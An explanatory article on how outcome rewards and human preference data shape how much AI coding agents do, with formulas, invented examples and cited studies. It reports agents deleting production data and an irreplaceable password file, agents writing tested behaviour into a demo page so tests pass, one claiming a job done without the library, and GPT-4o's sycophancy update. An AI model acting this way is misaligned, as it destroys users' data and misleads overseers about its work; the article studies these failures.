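# Outcome Rewards, Human Preferences and How Much AI Agents Do

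## What outcome rewards, preference data and an agent's footprint are

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command shell, file editor or web browser, over many steps to complete a task. A developer might describe a bug to a coding agent, which then reads the code, edits files, runs the tests and reports back. Agents often do more than the user asked for, such as rewriting code that already worked, retrying when it no longer makes sense, or changing files nobody mentioned. Usually this only makes the review longer, but it can also destroy data. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased a company's production database and its backup during a migration in 2026.

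How much an agent does depends in part on post-training, the training a model goes through after it has learned to predict text. The two signals that matter most here are outcome rewards and preference data. An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the end result passes a check. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right ones. Preference data record which of two or more responses human judges preferred. The same model is often trained on both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe that Lambert worked on. It uses about a million example answers, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with checkable answers.

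Training and the harness (the software around the model) both affect how much an agent does. The harness gives the model tools, sets its permissions and determines when it must ask the user before going on.

### What counts as overreach

A trajectory is the full record of one run: every step, tool call and result. The agent's footprint is everything it changes, calls, creates or uses in that run, whether or not the task needed it. Overreach is the part of the footprint that the user did not ask for and the task did not require. In code repair, overreach is usually over-editing, which means fixing the bug but changing more code than the smallest fix would.

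That definition is hard to apply because, for most tasks, nobody knows the least work the task requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from correct code. The study injects small, controlled errors into the reference solutions to 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, so the smallest patch is known in advance. It then measures how much a model's repair differs from that patch using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

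Outside code repair the boundary has to come from a person's reading of the request. Qu and colleagues write down, for each test scenario, the set $A$ of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. They then define an "overeager" action as

$$\text{Overeager}(op) \equiv op \notin A \,\land\, \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \,\lor\, \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

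Here $op$ is a single action, $\Sigma$ is the state of the environment (files, processes, network connections), and $R_{\text{sensitive}}$ is a predefined list of places such as SSH keys and shell history. An unauthorized action is overeager if it writes anything or reads something on the list. This is narrower than overreach as defined above. An agent that opens twenty ordinary source files the task did not need does nothing overeager by this definition, but those twenty calls still count toward its footprint.

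Their main example is a request to tidy a directory of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one, named .env.old, holds the only copy of the production passwords. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files. The check for success still passed because the trash was gone.

That example also shows that overreach differs from failure, since an agent can finish the task and overreach, or fail it without touching anything it shouldn't. Overreach also differs from obeying a malicious instruction, such as text an attacker has planted in a web page. In the tidy-up case, the request is innocent and there is no attacker. Qu and colleagues also exclude reward hacking, where a model satisfies the check without doing the job. Wordiness is a separate problem because it wastes the reader's time but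 changes nothing on their machine. Applying findings about long-winded chatbots to agents therefore requires further argument.

### Training on outcomes

Lambert describes training on an outcome reward as a cycle of sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating this many times with the same questions. For code, a common rule gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. Some set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

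Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the objective for single answers that a program can check. For an agent, the end state of the run takes the place of the answer:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\text{the end state of } \tau \text{ passes the check}\}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ is the task, $\tau$ is the trajectory, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the check passes and 0 otherwise. The formula uses no other information about $\tau$.

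In an invented example, a user writes, "The date parser gets leap years wrong, please fix it." The bug is in one line. During training, the model attempts the task three times.

| Run | What the agent did | Tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line run | Corrected the faulty line | Pass | 1 |
| Rewrite run | Corrected the line, rewrote the rest of the parser, and upgraded a library the project depends on | Pass | 1 |
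| Retry run | Made two edits that failed, corrected the line on the third attempt, and deleted an old file that looked stale | Pass | 1 |

What does the model learn from these? Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, works through the arithmetic for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

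$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

A positive advantage makes a run's steps more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. When all three runs score 1, every reward equals the mean, so the update is zero. If a fourth run fails, the mean drops to 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The one-line, rewrite and retry runs then each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the failing run gets about −1.73. In the retry run, the update applies to everything the model wrote, so the command that deleted the stale file becomes more likely along with the edit that fixed the bug.

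Outcome rewards can change an agent's footprint. Lambert describes the algorithm as raising the likelihood of behaviours that correlate with correct answers. If sprawling runs pass more often than tidy ones across thousands of tasks, the agent's runs will sprawl more. If library upgrades tend to break the tests, the agent will make fewer of them. The formula doesn't determine whether the footprint grows or shrinks, so an experiment is needed to find out.

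Problem selection may bias the result, though. Many developers discard problems that the starting model always or never solves, because a group of identical scores produces no update. Lambert reports that many keep only those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. On the remaining problems, one more attempt or a broader rewrite could plausibly turn a fail into a pass. A trivial leap-year bug would probably be discarded as too easy.

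Lambert and Verma differ on how far to trust such checks. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimization (pushing a score up while real quality falls) in areas like mathematics and code. Verma is warier because a program, though immune to flattery, can still measure the wrong thing. In one of his runs, the training score held at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The problem is more basic for footprint, which an ordinary test suite does not measure.

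### Training on preferences

Preference training starts with people. A judge sees two responses to the same request and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers then usually reduce to a plain winner and loser. The next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which response people would prefer. It gives each response a score $r$, and the standard assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. The training loss for a single pair is

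$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_c$ is the response the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected. The loss shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards responses with high scores, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. That penalty exists because the reward model is only a stand-in for human opinion, and a model that chases its score too hard ends up exploiting its errors. Lambert notes that many developers drop the drift penalty in long outcome-reward runs, so the two kinds of training can differ in how far they let a model move as well as in what they score.

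A shortcut skips the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction measures how much more probable the response is now than under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more than the rejected one.

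The effect on the three bug-fix runs depends on what the judge sees. Suppose the judge reads only the agent's closing message. The one-line run ends with "Fixed the leap-year bug. All tests pass." The retry run ends with the same words and doesn't mention the failed edits or the deleted file. The rewrite run ends by reporting the fix, a cleaner parser and an up-to-date library. A judge in a hurry may well put the rewrite first because it sounds like more work for the same request. The judge can't tell the other two runs apart. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data, and that bias would also favor the rewrite.

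If the judge sees the full record of changes, the order may flip. The run that changed one line probably comes first. It is less obvious which run comes last, because a needless rewrite takes someone an hour to review but can be undone with version control, whereas a deleted file with no other copy is gone.

Suppose the reward model gives the rewrite run 1.2 and the one-line run 0.4. The 0.8 difference means a 69% predicted chance that a judge prefers the rewrite. If the judge who read the message prefers the rewrite, the loss is about 0.37 and training adjusts the scores only slightly. If the judge who read the changes prefers the one-line run, the loss is about 1.17 and training lowers the rewrite's score relative to the one-line run's. The same runs, with the same test results, can therefore train the reward model to favor either a larger or a smaller footprint, depending on which judge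 compares them.

The reward model also needs the changes as input. If it scores only the closing messages, the careful judge's verdict becomes a label on two short texts, one of which mentions a cleaner parser, and the model may learn something about phrasing and nothing about diffs. The conversation data Lambert describes has a similar gap, because collectors normally record a preference only at the final prompt, though some record one at every turn. Most of an agent's footprint arises in the steps before the end.

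### Comparisons, demonstrations and written rules

People easily group three different things under "human feedback". One is comparisons, the pairs just described, which carry negative information because each pair includes a response the model should move away from.

Demonstrations are finished examples for the model to imitate, and training on them raises the probability of each successive word the demonstrator wrote. A thousand demonstrations of one-line fixes will pull a model towards one-line fixes, but none of them contains a rewrite marked as wrong. Demonstrations can also fail to teach how much work is enough. Verma describes fine-tuning a model on expert search sessions in which the person looked at thin results and searched again. The model learned to write tidy queries like the experts', but given a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. This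 was a single project, and its model did too little rather than too much, but the skill it lacked, judging when to stop, is the one at issue here.

A training signal can also come from an AI grader that applies written rules. A language model reads a response and a rule, such as "mark down any change outside the file the user named", and returns a score or picks a winner. The mathematics of preference training is the same whether a person or a model does the judging. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an "oracle" that compares two answers, which may be a human labeler or a scoring model. The difference does matter for what determines an agent's footprint. If a model keeps its edits small after training against that rule, that is evidence that somebody wrote an effective rule, but it tells us little about whether ordinary users would reward restraint when shown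 two results side by side. Developers still use human comparisons too. According to Lambert, academic work finds AI-generated preferences about as good, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

The format of the data doesn't show its source either. Developers can build preference pairs automatically by marking a correct answer as preferred over an incorrect one. A preference method such as DPO then trains the model on outcome information. Readers therefore can't tell from "trained with DPO" whether a model learned from human preferences or from outcomes.

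### The question in exact form

A developer could compare how outcome rewards and human preferences affect an agent's footprint by post-training the same starting model on both, in the same harness, and changing only one at a time. One view is that changing the outcome rewards would affect the footprint more, and another is that changing the human comparisons would. A third is that instructions and the harness matter more than either, which is a reason to keep the harness fixed during the comparison.

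The question arises partly from a result in *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a study of code repair in Python and Verilog, a hardware design language. When the reward was for correctness alone, repairs became more accurate as training went on, but the edits also grew larger. The obvious remedy is to penalize overreach. The other half of the question is whether the penalty keeps the footprint small to the end of training when the model is also rewarded for finishing tasks, and how many fewer tasks it completes as a result.

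*CROCODIL* (2026) supplies a concrete version. It multiplies a similarity reward, which is lower for larger edits, by an execution reward for whether the edited code does its job:

$$R = R_{\text{sim}} \times R_{\text{exec}}$$

If a failed test sets $R_{\text{exec}}$ to zero, a failed fix gets no reward however small it is, and among working fixes the smaller edit gets a higher reward. On the leap-year bug, this would finally distinguish the one-line run from the rewrite run. It would not distinguish the one-line run from the retry run, because both end with the same corrected function and the formula does not penalize two failed attempts or a file deleted somewhere else.

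## The case that outcome rewards decide how much agents do

None of the test-based rewards described so far would mark down the retry run for the file it deleted. People who think outcome rewards decide an agent's footprint start from that gap, and their argument runs like this:

1. Outcome rewards now carry most of the training that turns a language model into an agent.
2. Those rewards don't depend on extra actions, provided the final check passes.
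3. Where an extra attempt raises the chance of passing, outcome training makes extra attempts more common.
4. So agents learn broad, persistent effort, whether or not anybody prefers it.

The claim that outcome rewards do not count extra actions follows from the formula. The other claims depend on how developers train agents and how extra work affects the pass rate, and the evidence on both is patchier.

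### How much training uses outcome rewards

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024), post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours used to train the model, or about 0.2%. DeepSeek described the purpose of post-training as aligning the model with human preferences and unlocking more of its potential.

The emphasis then moved towards checkable tasks. DeepSeek trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the same base model with only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company avoided a neural reward model because it found that such models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained specialist models with GRPO on domain-specific tasks and rewards. It also replaced its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage with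 on-policy distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher's word-by-word probabilities on text it generates itself. By *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company was keeping its algorithms unchanged and concentrating on verifiable tasks and interactive environments for agents. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to the scale, diversity and verifiability of that data.

That is good evidence about where the improvement came from, but it doesn't show what share of training was reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data and code, reports that post-training took about nine days, including imitation of example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. Pretraining still used most of the GPU hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the best way to divide a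 fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning for small research models. Reinforcement learning's share was about 20% at the low end of the paper's range and 28% at the high end. This experimental result doesn't show how any company divided its compute.

The argument requires figures that separate outcome rewards from preference data, and none of these do. Even if they did, compute is a poor measure of influence. A developer could use nearly all its reinforcement learning compute on unit tests and still override the habits the agent learned from them with a short round of preference training at the end.

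A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Agents form habits such as retrying and editing widely on long runs with tools, and the training on those runs relies heavily on whether the task succeeded. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 includes an orchestrator, a model that divides a job among several sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the orchestrator's reward as the task outcome plus two bonuses, one for a real speed-up from working in parallel and one for getting all the sub-agents to finish. Moonshot reduces both bonuses to zero over training, so by the end only the task outcome counts. The bonuses are meant to help the model explore early on, and removing them is meant to stop it from launching pointless sub-agents to collect them, though the published description isn't detailed enough for outsiders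 to reproduce.

Some training recipes reward more than the outcome. The one in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives +1 for success and −1 for failure, then adds 0.1 for each valid turn that calls a tool, up to a maximum of 1. If an agent trained this way makes many calls, the obvious explanation is that its trainers rewarded them. The argument in this section concerns agents trained without such a bonus.

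### Indifference and pressure

The claim that the reward does not depend on extra actions is easy to confuse with the claim that it encourages them, but the two are distinct in the mathematics of training.

Suppose that at some point in a run the model can take an optional action, such as deleting an old file. It does so with probability $p$. The run passes with probability $q_1$ if the model takes the action and $q_0$ if it doesn't. The average reward is then $J = p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0$. Training adjusts an internal score $\theta$ that sets the probability through $p = \sigma(\theta)$, with the same $\sigma$ as in the reward model's loss. The direction of the adjustment is

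$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(q_1 - q_0)$$

If the action makes no difference to the result, $q_1 = q_0$ and the expression is zero for any $p$, so the reward is indifferent to the action. If the action raises the pass rate from 60% to 65% and the model takes it one time in five, the expression is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.008$. This push is small, but it keeps the same sign over thousands of updates, which puts steady pressure on the model to take the action. If the action lowers the pass rate, the push is negative.

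Outcome training has no systematic tendency to spread or remove a habit that is equally common in passing and failing runs. In the leap-year example's group of three passes and one failure, the retry run's deletion got an advantage of +0.58, as did everything else in the run. But a model with a habit of deleting files will also delete them in runs that fail, where the advantage is −1.73. If the habit is equally common in both kinds of run, its average advantage is $0.75 \times 0.58 - 0.25 \times 1.73$, which is zero to within rounding. A real batch contains only a few runs of each task, so such a habit can still become more or less common by luck.

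So an indifferent reward leaves the earlier habit in place. An experiment in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits this prediction. The researchers trained models to answer questions about images, using the same data, prompts and accuracy objective, but one model had first gone through a stage that rewarded tool use. During the later training, the model without that stage made about one tool call per question. The model with it made three to five, although the later stage paid no bonus for calls. (The calls may also have been useful enough to earn their keep, which would be pressure and not mere persistence.)

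This is a problem for the view that outcome rewards decide everything. If an action doesn't affect the reward, then how often the agent takes it was set earlier in training, by pretraining text, demonstrations, preference data, or a bonus that has since been removed. Kimi's orchestrator may have learned to launch too many sub-agents while the bonus was in force. If the surplus ones neither help nor hurt, setting the bonus to zero wouldn't teach it to launch fewer. The argument therefore holds only if outcome rewards favor or penalize the kinds of extra work that people complain about.

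### Three attempts at a 30% chance

Retrying is the behavior that outcome rewards most plausibly encourage. Suppose one attempt at fixing a bug has a 30% chance of working and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts works is $1 - 0.7^3$, or 65.7%. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of doing damage that the tests don't cover, such as overwriting a configuration file, the chance that three attempts do some damage is $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14.3%.

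| Attempts made | At least one works | Some unseen damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 40.1% |

The reward depends only on the middle column. Making three attempts instead of one more than doubles the average reward. It also nearly triples the damage, which doesn't affect the reward. According to Lambert, many developers keep tasks with pass rates between 20% and 80% for training, so the agent would train on tasks like this one, which has a 30% pass rate.

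The table's figures are for an agent that makes every attempt, even after a success. An agent that stops at its first success, with a limit of three attempts, makes 2.19 attempts on average and does damage in 10.5% of runs. The agent has to know when it has succeeded to do this. If it can't run the tests, it may overwrite a good fix with a bad one, and the gain from retrying shrinks.

An obvious reply is that extra work already has a price, because agents run under limits on tokens and time. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give the condition under which a tool call pays:

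$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{\mathcal{R}}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{no tool}})$$

$C$ is the cost of each option, $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward for a correct answer, and $\lambda$ is how heavily training weighs cost. With $\lambda = 0$, a tool call is worth making even if it rescues only one answer in ten thousand. A hard limit doesn't change $\lambda$. It adds no penalty until a run reaches it, and agents can settle well below it. In one of Zeng and colleagues' training runs, the model's average rose to 6.8 turns with tool calls, under a limit of 16.

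A length penalty lowers the reward for longer outputs. DeepSeek applied different length penalties when training each of *DeepSeek-V4*'s three reasoning modes. But the number of tokens an agent uses is a bad proxy for the consequences of its actions. Rewriting a parser takes more tokens than correcting one line, so a length penalty would discourage the rewrite. Deleting a file takes one short command, and opening it first to see whether anyone needs it takes more tokens, so the penalty would, if anything, favor deleting the file without checking.

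Length penalties can also be weak in practice. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three models with and without a length penalty in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. Two of the three wrote slightly longer reasoning when trained with the penalty than when trained on outcomes alone.

The better objection is that extra actions sometimes break the task, which does lower the reward. For example, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that could crop and zoom into an image. When the reward depended only on the final answer, training mostly reduced the harm that tool use did to the answers. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool increased the number of calls. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), the agents that thought for longer before acting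 made fewer calls, succeeded on more than 70% of them, and outperformed agents that called tools quickly and often.

So outcome training can reduce an agent's footprint, and it probably does reduce careless actions that make the tests fail. But the objection only covers breakage that the check catches. Over many tasks, training will discourage library upgrades that make the tests fail, but not deletions that leave them passing. An agent trained this way might have fewer harmful habits, but those that remain would be the hardest to notice.

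### Do passing runs contain more needless work?

If outcome rewards push agents towards extra work, one might expect passing runs to contain more of it than failing runs. Wei and colleagues looked for this in mathematical reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no post-training, using GRPO with rule-based rewards for correct and properly formatted answers. In each run that reached the right answer, they found the first sentence at which a program could extract and verify that answer, which made everything after it potentially unnecessary.

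During training, accuracy improved, and words associated with checking became more common both before and after the point where a run first reached the right answer. Failing runs may never reach it, so to compare them with passing runs, the researchers counted how often each run repeated its own final answer. Passing runs did this more often than failing runs on the same problem. The researchers describe the gap as slight at the start of training and argue that it then reinforces itself. GRPO gives every sentence of a passing run the same positive advantage, so needless sentences get credit along with useful ones.

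Most of the later reasoning does seem to have been unnecessary. Wei and colleagues propose dynamic rollout editing, which cuts a run shortly after the verified answer appears, has the model write its final response again, and ranks the shortened run above the original. On three Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length, this reduced reasoning to between 72% and 78% of its original length, and average accuracy changed by no more than a point. But outcome training without the edits also shortened those models' reasoning, by between 2% and 9%, which is awkward for the argument. The growth in checking appeared in a model that was learning to reason from scratch.

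For tool use, another group found the opposite pattern. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University and elsewhere trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with access to tools. Here the failing runs contained more tool calls, partly because a model whose call fails tends to try again. Let $\bar m^{+}$ be the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in passing runs and $\bar m^{-}$ the same for failing runs. The total credit that training assigns to tool calls is

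$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens and $\sigma$ the spread of the rewards. The credit is negative exactly when failing runs have more tool-call tokens per turn. The common practice of averaging over tokens makes matters worse, because long failing runs then count for more. In 73.6% of the training batches, that weighting turned positive credit negative.

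This can be true even if outcome rewards favor retrying, though the two seem to conflict. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 runs at a task, with a 30% chance of success on each attempt. After a failed first attempt, it retries once half the time. The first attempt succeeds in 300 runs. Of the other 700, the model gives up in 350 and retries in 350, and 105 of the retries succeed. Retries appear in 26% of the passing runs and 41% of the failing ones, so retrying is associated with failure. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.405 overall and 0.30 for runs with a retry, so training discourages retrying. But runs where the model gave up average zero, so training discourages giving up much more. Those are the only two options after a failed first attempt, so the model ends up retrying more.

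Real training is more complicated than this. In the Hong Kong experiment, the rate of tool use stayed broadly steady, but fewer of the calls ran successfully and the number of calls in failing runs went up. The negative credit seems to have made the calls worse without reducing their number.

The same reasoning weakens the evidence from Wei and colleagues. If retries can be more common in failing runs even when training encourages them, then repeated answers can be more common in passing runs even when training doesn't encourage them. Whether training encourages continuing depends on whether continuing at that moment changes the result. Once the answer is right, it mostly doesn't, but the model isn't told that its answer is right. Because some checks catch mistakes, checking improves results on average, and the habit could then spread to cases where there was no mistake. That would explain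 why checking words increased both before and after the correct answer. An agent that reruns a test suite or opens one more file is in much the same position.

### Changing only the reward

The weakest evidence for the argument compares models after training. Zeng and colleagues gave 16 models arithmetic word problems that the models could usually solve without help, and counted how often each one called a tool. Models that had learned to use tools through outcome rewards averaged 1.42 calls per problem, 65% more than the 0.86 averaged by ordinary open models.

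But the large commercial and open models accessed through an API averaged only 0.53, and they include DeepSeek-R1, whose makers relied heavily on outcome rewards. Within the outcome-trained group, averages ran from 0.21 to 3.09. The models differ in size, starting point, training data and demonstrations, any of which could account for the gap. Any comparison of a finished "outcome-trained" model with a finished "preference-trained" one has this problem, whatever habit it measures, especially since most finished models have had some of both kinds of training.

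Zeng and colleagues then measured how individual models changed during training. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, first on demonstrations and then on outcome rewards alone. During the outcome stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 2.2 to 6.8 tool-using turns per problem. To judge whether the increase was necessary, the researchers estimated the most calls a model reasonably needs. They sampled 1,024 attempts per problem and recorded the largest number of calls in any correct one. The trained models consistently exceeded that estimate.

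To test whether the reward caused the rise in tool calls, the researchers continued training the outcome-trained models but deducted 0.05 per tool call from the reward for a correct answer. Across three test sets, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and the 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Average accuracy dropped by 1.1 points in the smaller model and rose by 0.9 in the larger one.

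The averages obscure one drop in accuracy. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition, the smaller model fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. With eight tries at each of thirty problems, that is a difference of ten answers out of 240, which could be noise or the result of making fewer calls when they matter. On the easy arithmetic problems, the penalty cut calls from 2.2 to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy. Outcome training had taught the model to use the tool on problems where it made no difference.

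This is the best support for the argument, because the model and the task stay fixed while the reward changes. Its scope is limited, though, because calling a Python interpreter to do arithmetic takes time but doesn't break anything. The closest evidence on changes to files is the code-repair study in which edits grew as training on correctness alone continued.

The same work also shows that later training can reverse a habit learned through outcome rewards. Zeng and colleagues took ReTool-32B, an existing model that had learned tool use that way, and trained it with DPO on pairs that compared a run with few calls to a run with many. Its calls fell by 82.8% and its accuracy went up. No person judged those pairs, so this isn't evidence that human preferences decide how much agents do.

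### Effort goes where the check is

The argument's conclusion, that agents learn broad and persistent effort, joins two claims that come apart in practice.

Persistence has the better support, since developers want it and train for it. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent, lists stopping too early among the main failures that imitation can't fix, since a premature stop "may look fluent while failing the task". The developers built one reward for complete success and another for progress through the steps. They don't add the progress reward to successful runs, which already satisfy every item on the progress checklist. These rewards discourage the agent from quitting, but neither favors successful runs that did less.

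In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two coding agents a working data table written for the React web framework and told them to rebuild it as a reusable library for Angular, another web framework. Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour and varied whether the agents could run them while working. The agents saw only the tests' names and results, never their code.

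Without access to the tests, all six runs produced a real but incomplete library, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, though, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this in one of these runs by disabling the library's column-resizing code, after which all 29 resizing tests still passed. In another run, the agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library and said in its closing message that the job was done. In the remaining run with access, the agent never ran the tests. It built a proper library and passed 161 tests.

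One agent ran the tests 114 times, which shows persistence, but the agents also dropped work that the tests didn't cover. Without the tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in every run and packaged the library for publication. In its six runs with the tests, it did neither. An agent that overreached everywhere would have done more of this unrequested work.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found a similar stopping point in a larger test of ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 95% of requests when given separately but only 51% in chains. They tended to declare a request finished once their own tests passed, and rarely found the mistakes those tests had missed. Agent-written code that had passed an outside check was nearly as good a base for later requests as human-written code.

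The evidence suggests that outcome rewards make agents persist at passing the check and neglect whatever it doesn't cover. As a result, agents can do more or less than they otherwise would. An agent may try ten fixes to make a test pass but skip the documentation, and the reward gives it no reason to ask before deleting a stale file that is in the way. When something blocks the task outright, agents' behavior also depends heavily on their instructions and permissions.

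It is still unclear whether outcome training produced this pattern in commercial agents. Ma and colleagues raise the possibility but could not confirm it, because they varied the agents' instructions and access to the tests but could not control how Anthropic and OpenAI trained the models.

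## The case that human preferences still decide it

The case for human preferences starts from the fact that outcome training tends not to change habits that don't affect the final check. If a one-line fix and a full rewrite both pass the tests, they earn the same outcome reward, but another signal in the training mix, even a weak one, can favor one over the other. Proponents also argue that preference signals have changed how released products behave while making up only part of the reward. They suggest that agents may even have learned to do too much from judges who liked work that looked thorough.

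### When every run passes

Suppose a developer adds the two signals together, so that each run earns

$$R = T + w\,r$$

where $T$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $w$ is the weight on that score. If the model takes an optional action with probability $p$, and the action changes the pass rate by $\Delta q$ and the average preference score by $\Delta r$, the earlier formula for the direction of training becomes

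$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(\Delta q + w\,\Delta r)$$

When $\Delta q$ is zero, the sign depends only on $\Delta r$. A smaller $w$ slows the change but doesn't reverse it.

GRPO can remove even the slowdown, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the leap-year example, suppose the closing message of the rewrite run scores 1.2 and the identical messages of the one-line and retry runs score 0.4 each. If all three runs pass and $w$ is 0.01, the rewards are 1.012, 1.004 and 1.004, which gives the rewrite an advantage of +1.41 and the other two −0.71. Any positive $w$ gives the same advantages, apart from the effect of a small constant that many implementations add to the denominator. But GRPO magnifies the reward model's mistakes in the same way. If the rewrite's message had scored only 0.001 higher than the others, for no good reason, the advantages would have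 been the same.

Adding a failing run to the group almost hides the preference signal. If the failing run's message also scores 0.4, the rewrite gets an advantage of +0.59, the other two passing runs get +0.57, and the failing run gets −1.73. The difference between the passing runs is small, but the outcome reward does not offset it.

The strength of the tie-breaker depends on how often every run passes. With eight attempts at a task that the model solves 80% of the time, all eight pass in about 17% of groups. At a 95% solve rate, all eight pass in 66%. Ties should become more common as a model improves, but developers tend to remove the tasks that produce them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that when its coding agent began to solve most of its training problems, the company selected and created harder ones. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026)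 describes a training recipe that makes eight attempts per task and skips any task whose pass rate is above a limit, set between 90% and 95%.

The argument fails where extra work raises the pass rate. Suppose judges dislike the extra work enough to score it 0.4 lower. The table shows how heavily their dislike must be weighted to outweigh the gain in passing.

| Extra work | Change in pass rate | Weight needed |
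|---|---|---|
| Rewriting code that already works | 0 | Any above 0 |
| An optional step that raises the pass rate from 60% to 65% | +0.05 | Above 0.125 |
| Three attempts instead of one, each with a 30% chance | +0.357 | Above 0.89 |

A weak preference can therefore determine whether an agent rewrites a working parser, but not whether it keeps retrying a hard bug. The preference also can't determine anything the judge doesn't see, such as the file deletion in the retry run. How often the agent deletes files like that would depend on what it learned earlier.

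### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

The best-known case of an added preference signal changing a released model involved conversation rather than agents. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

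OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once and that their relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

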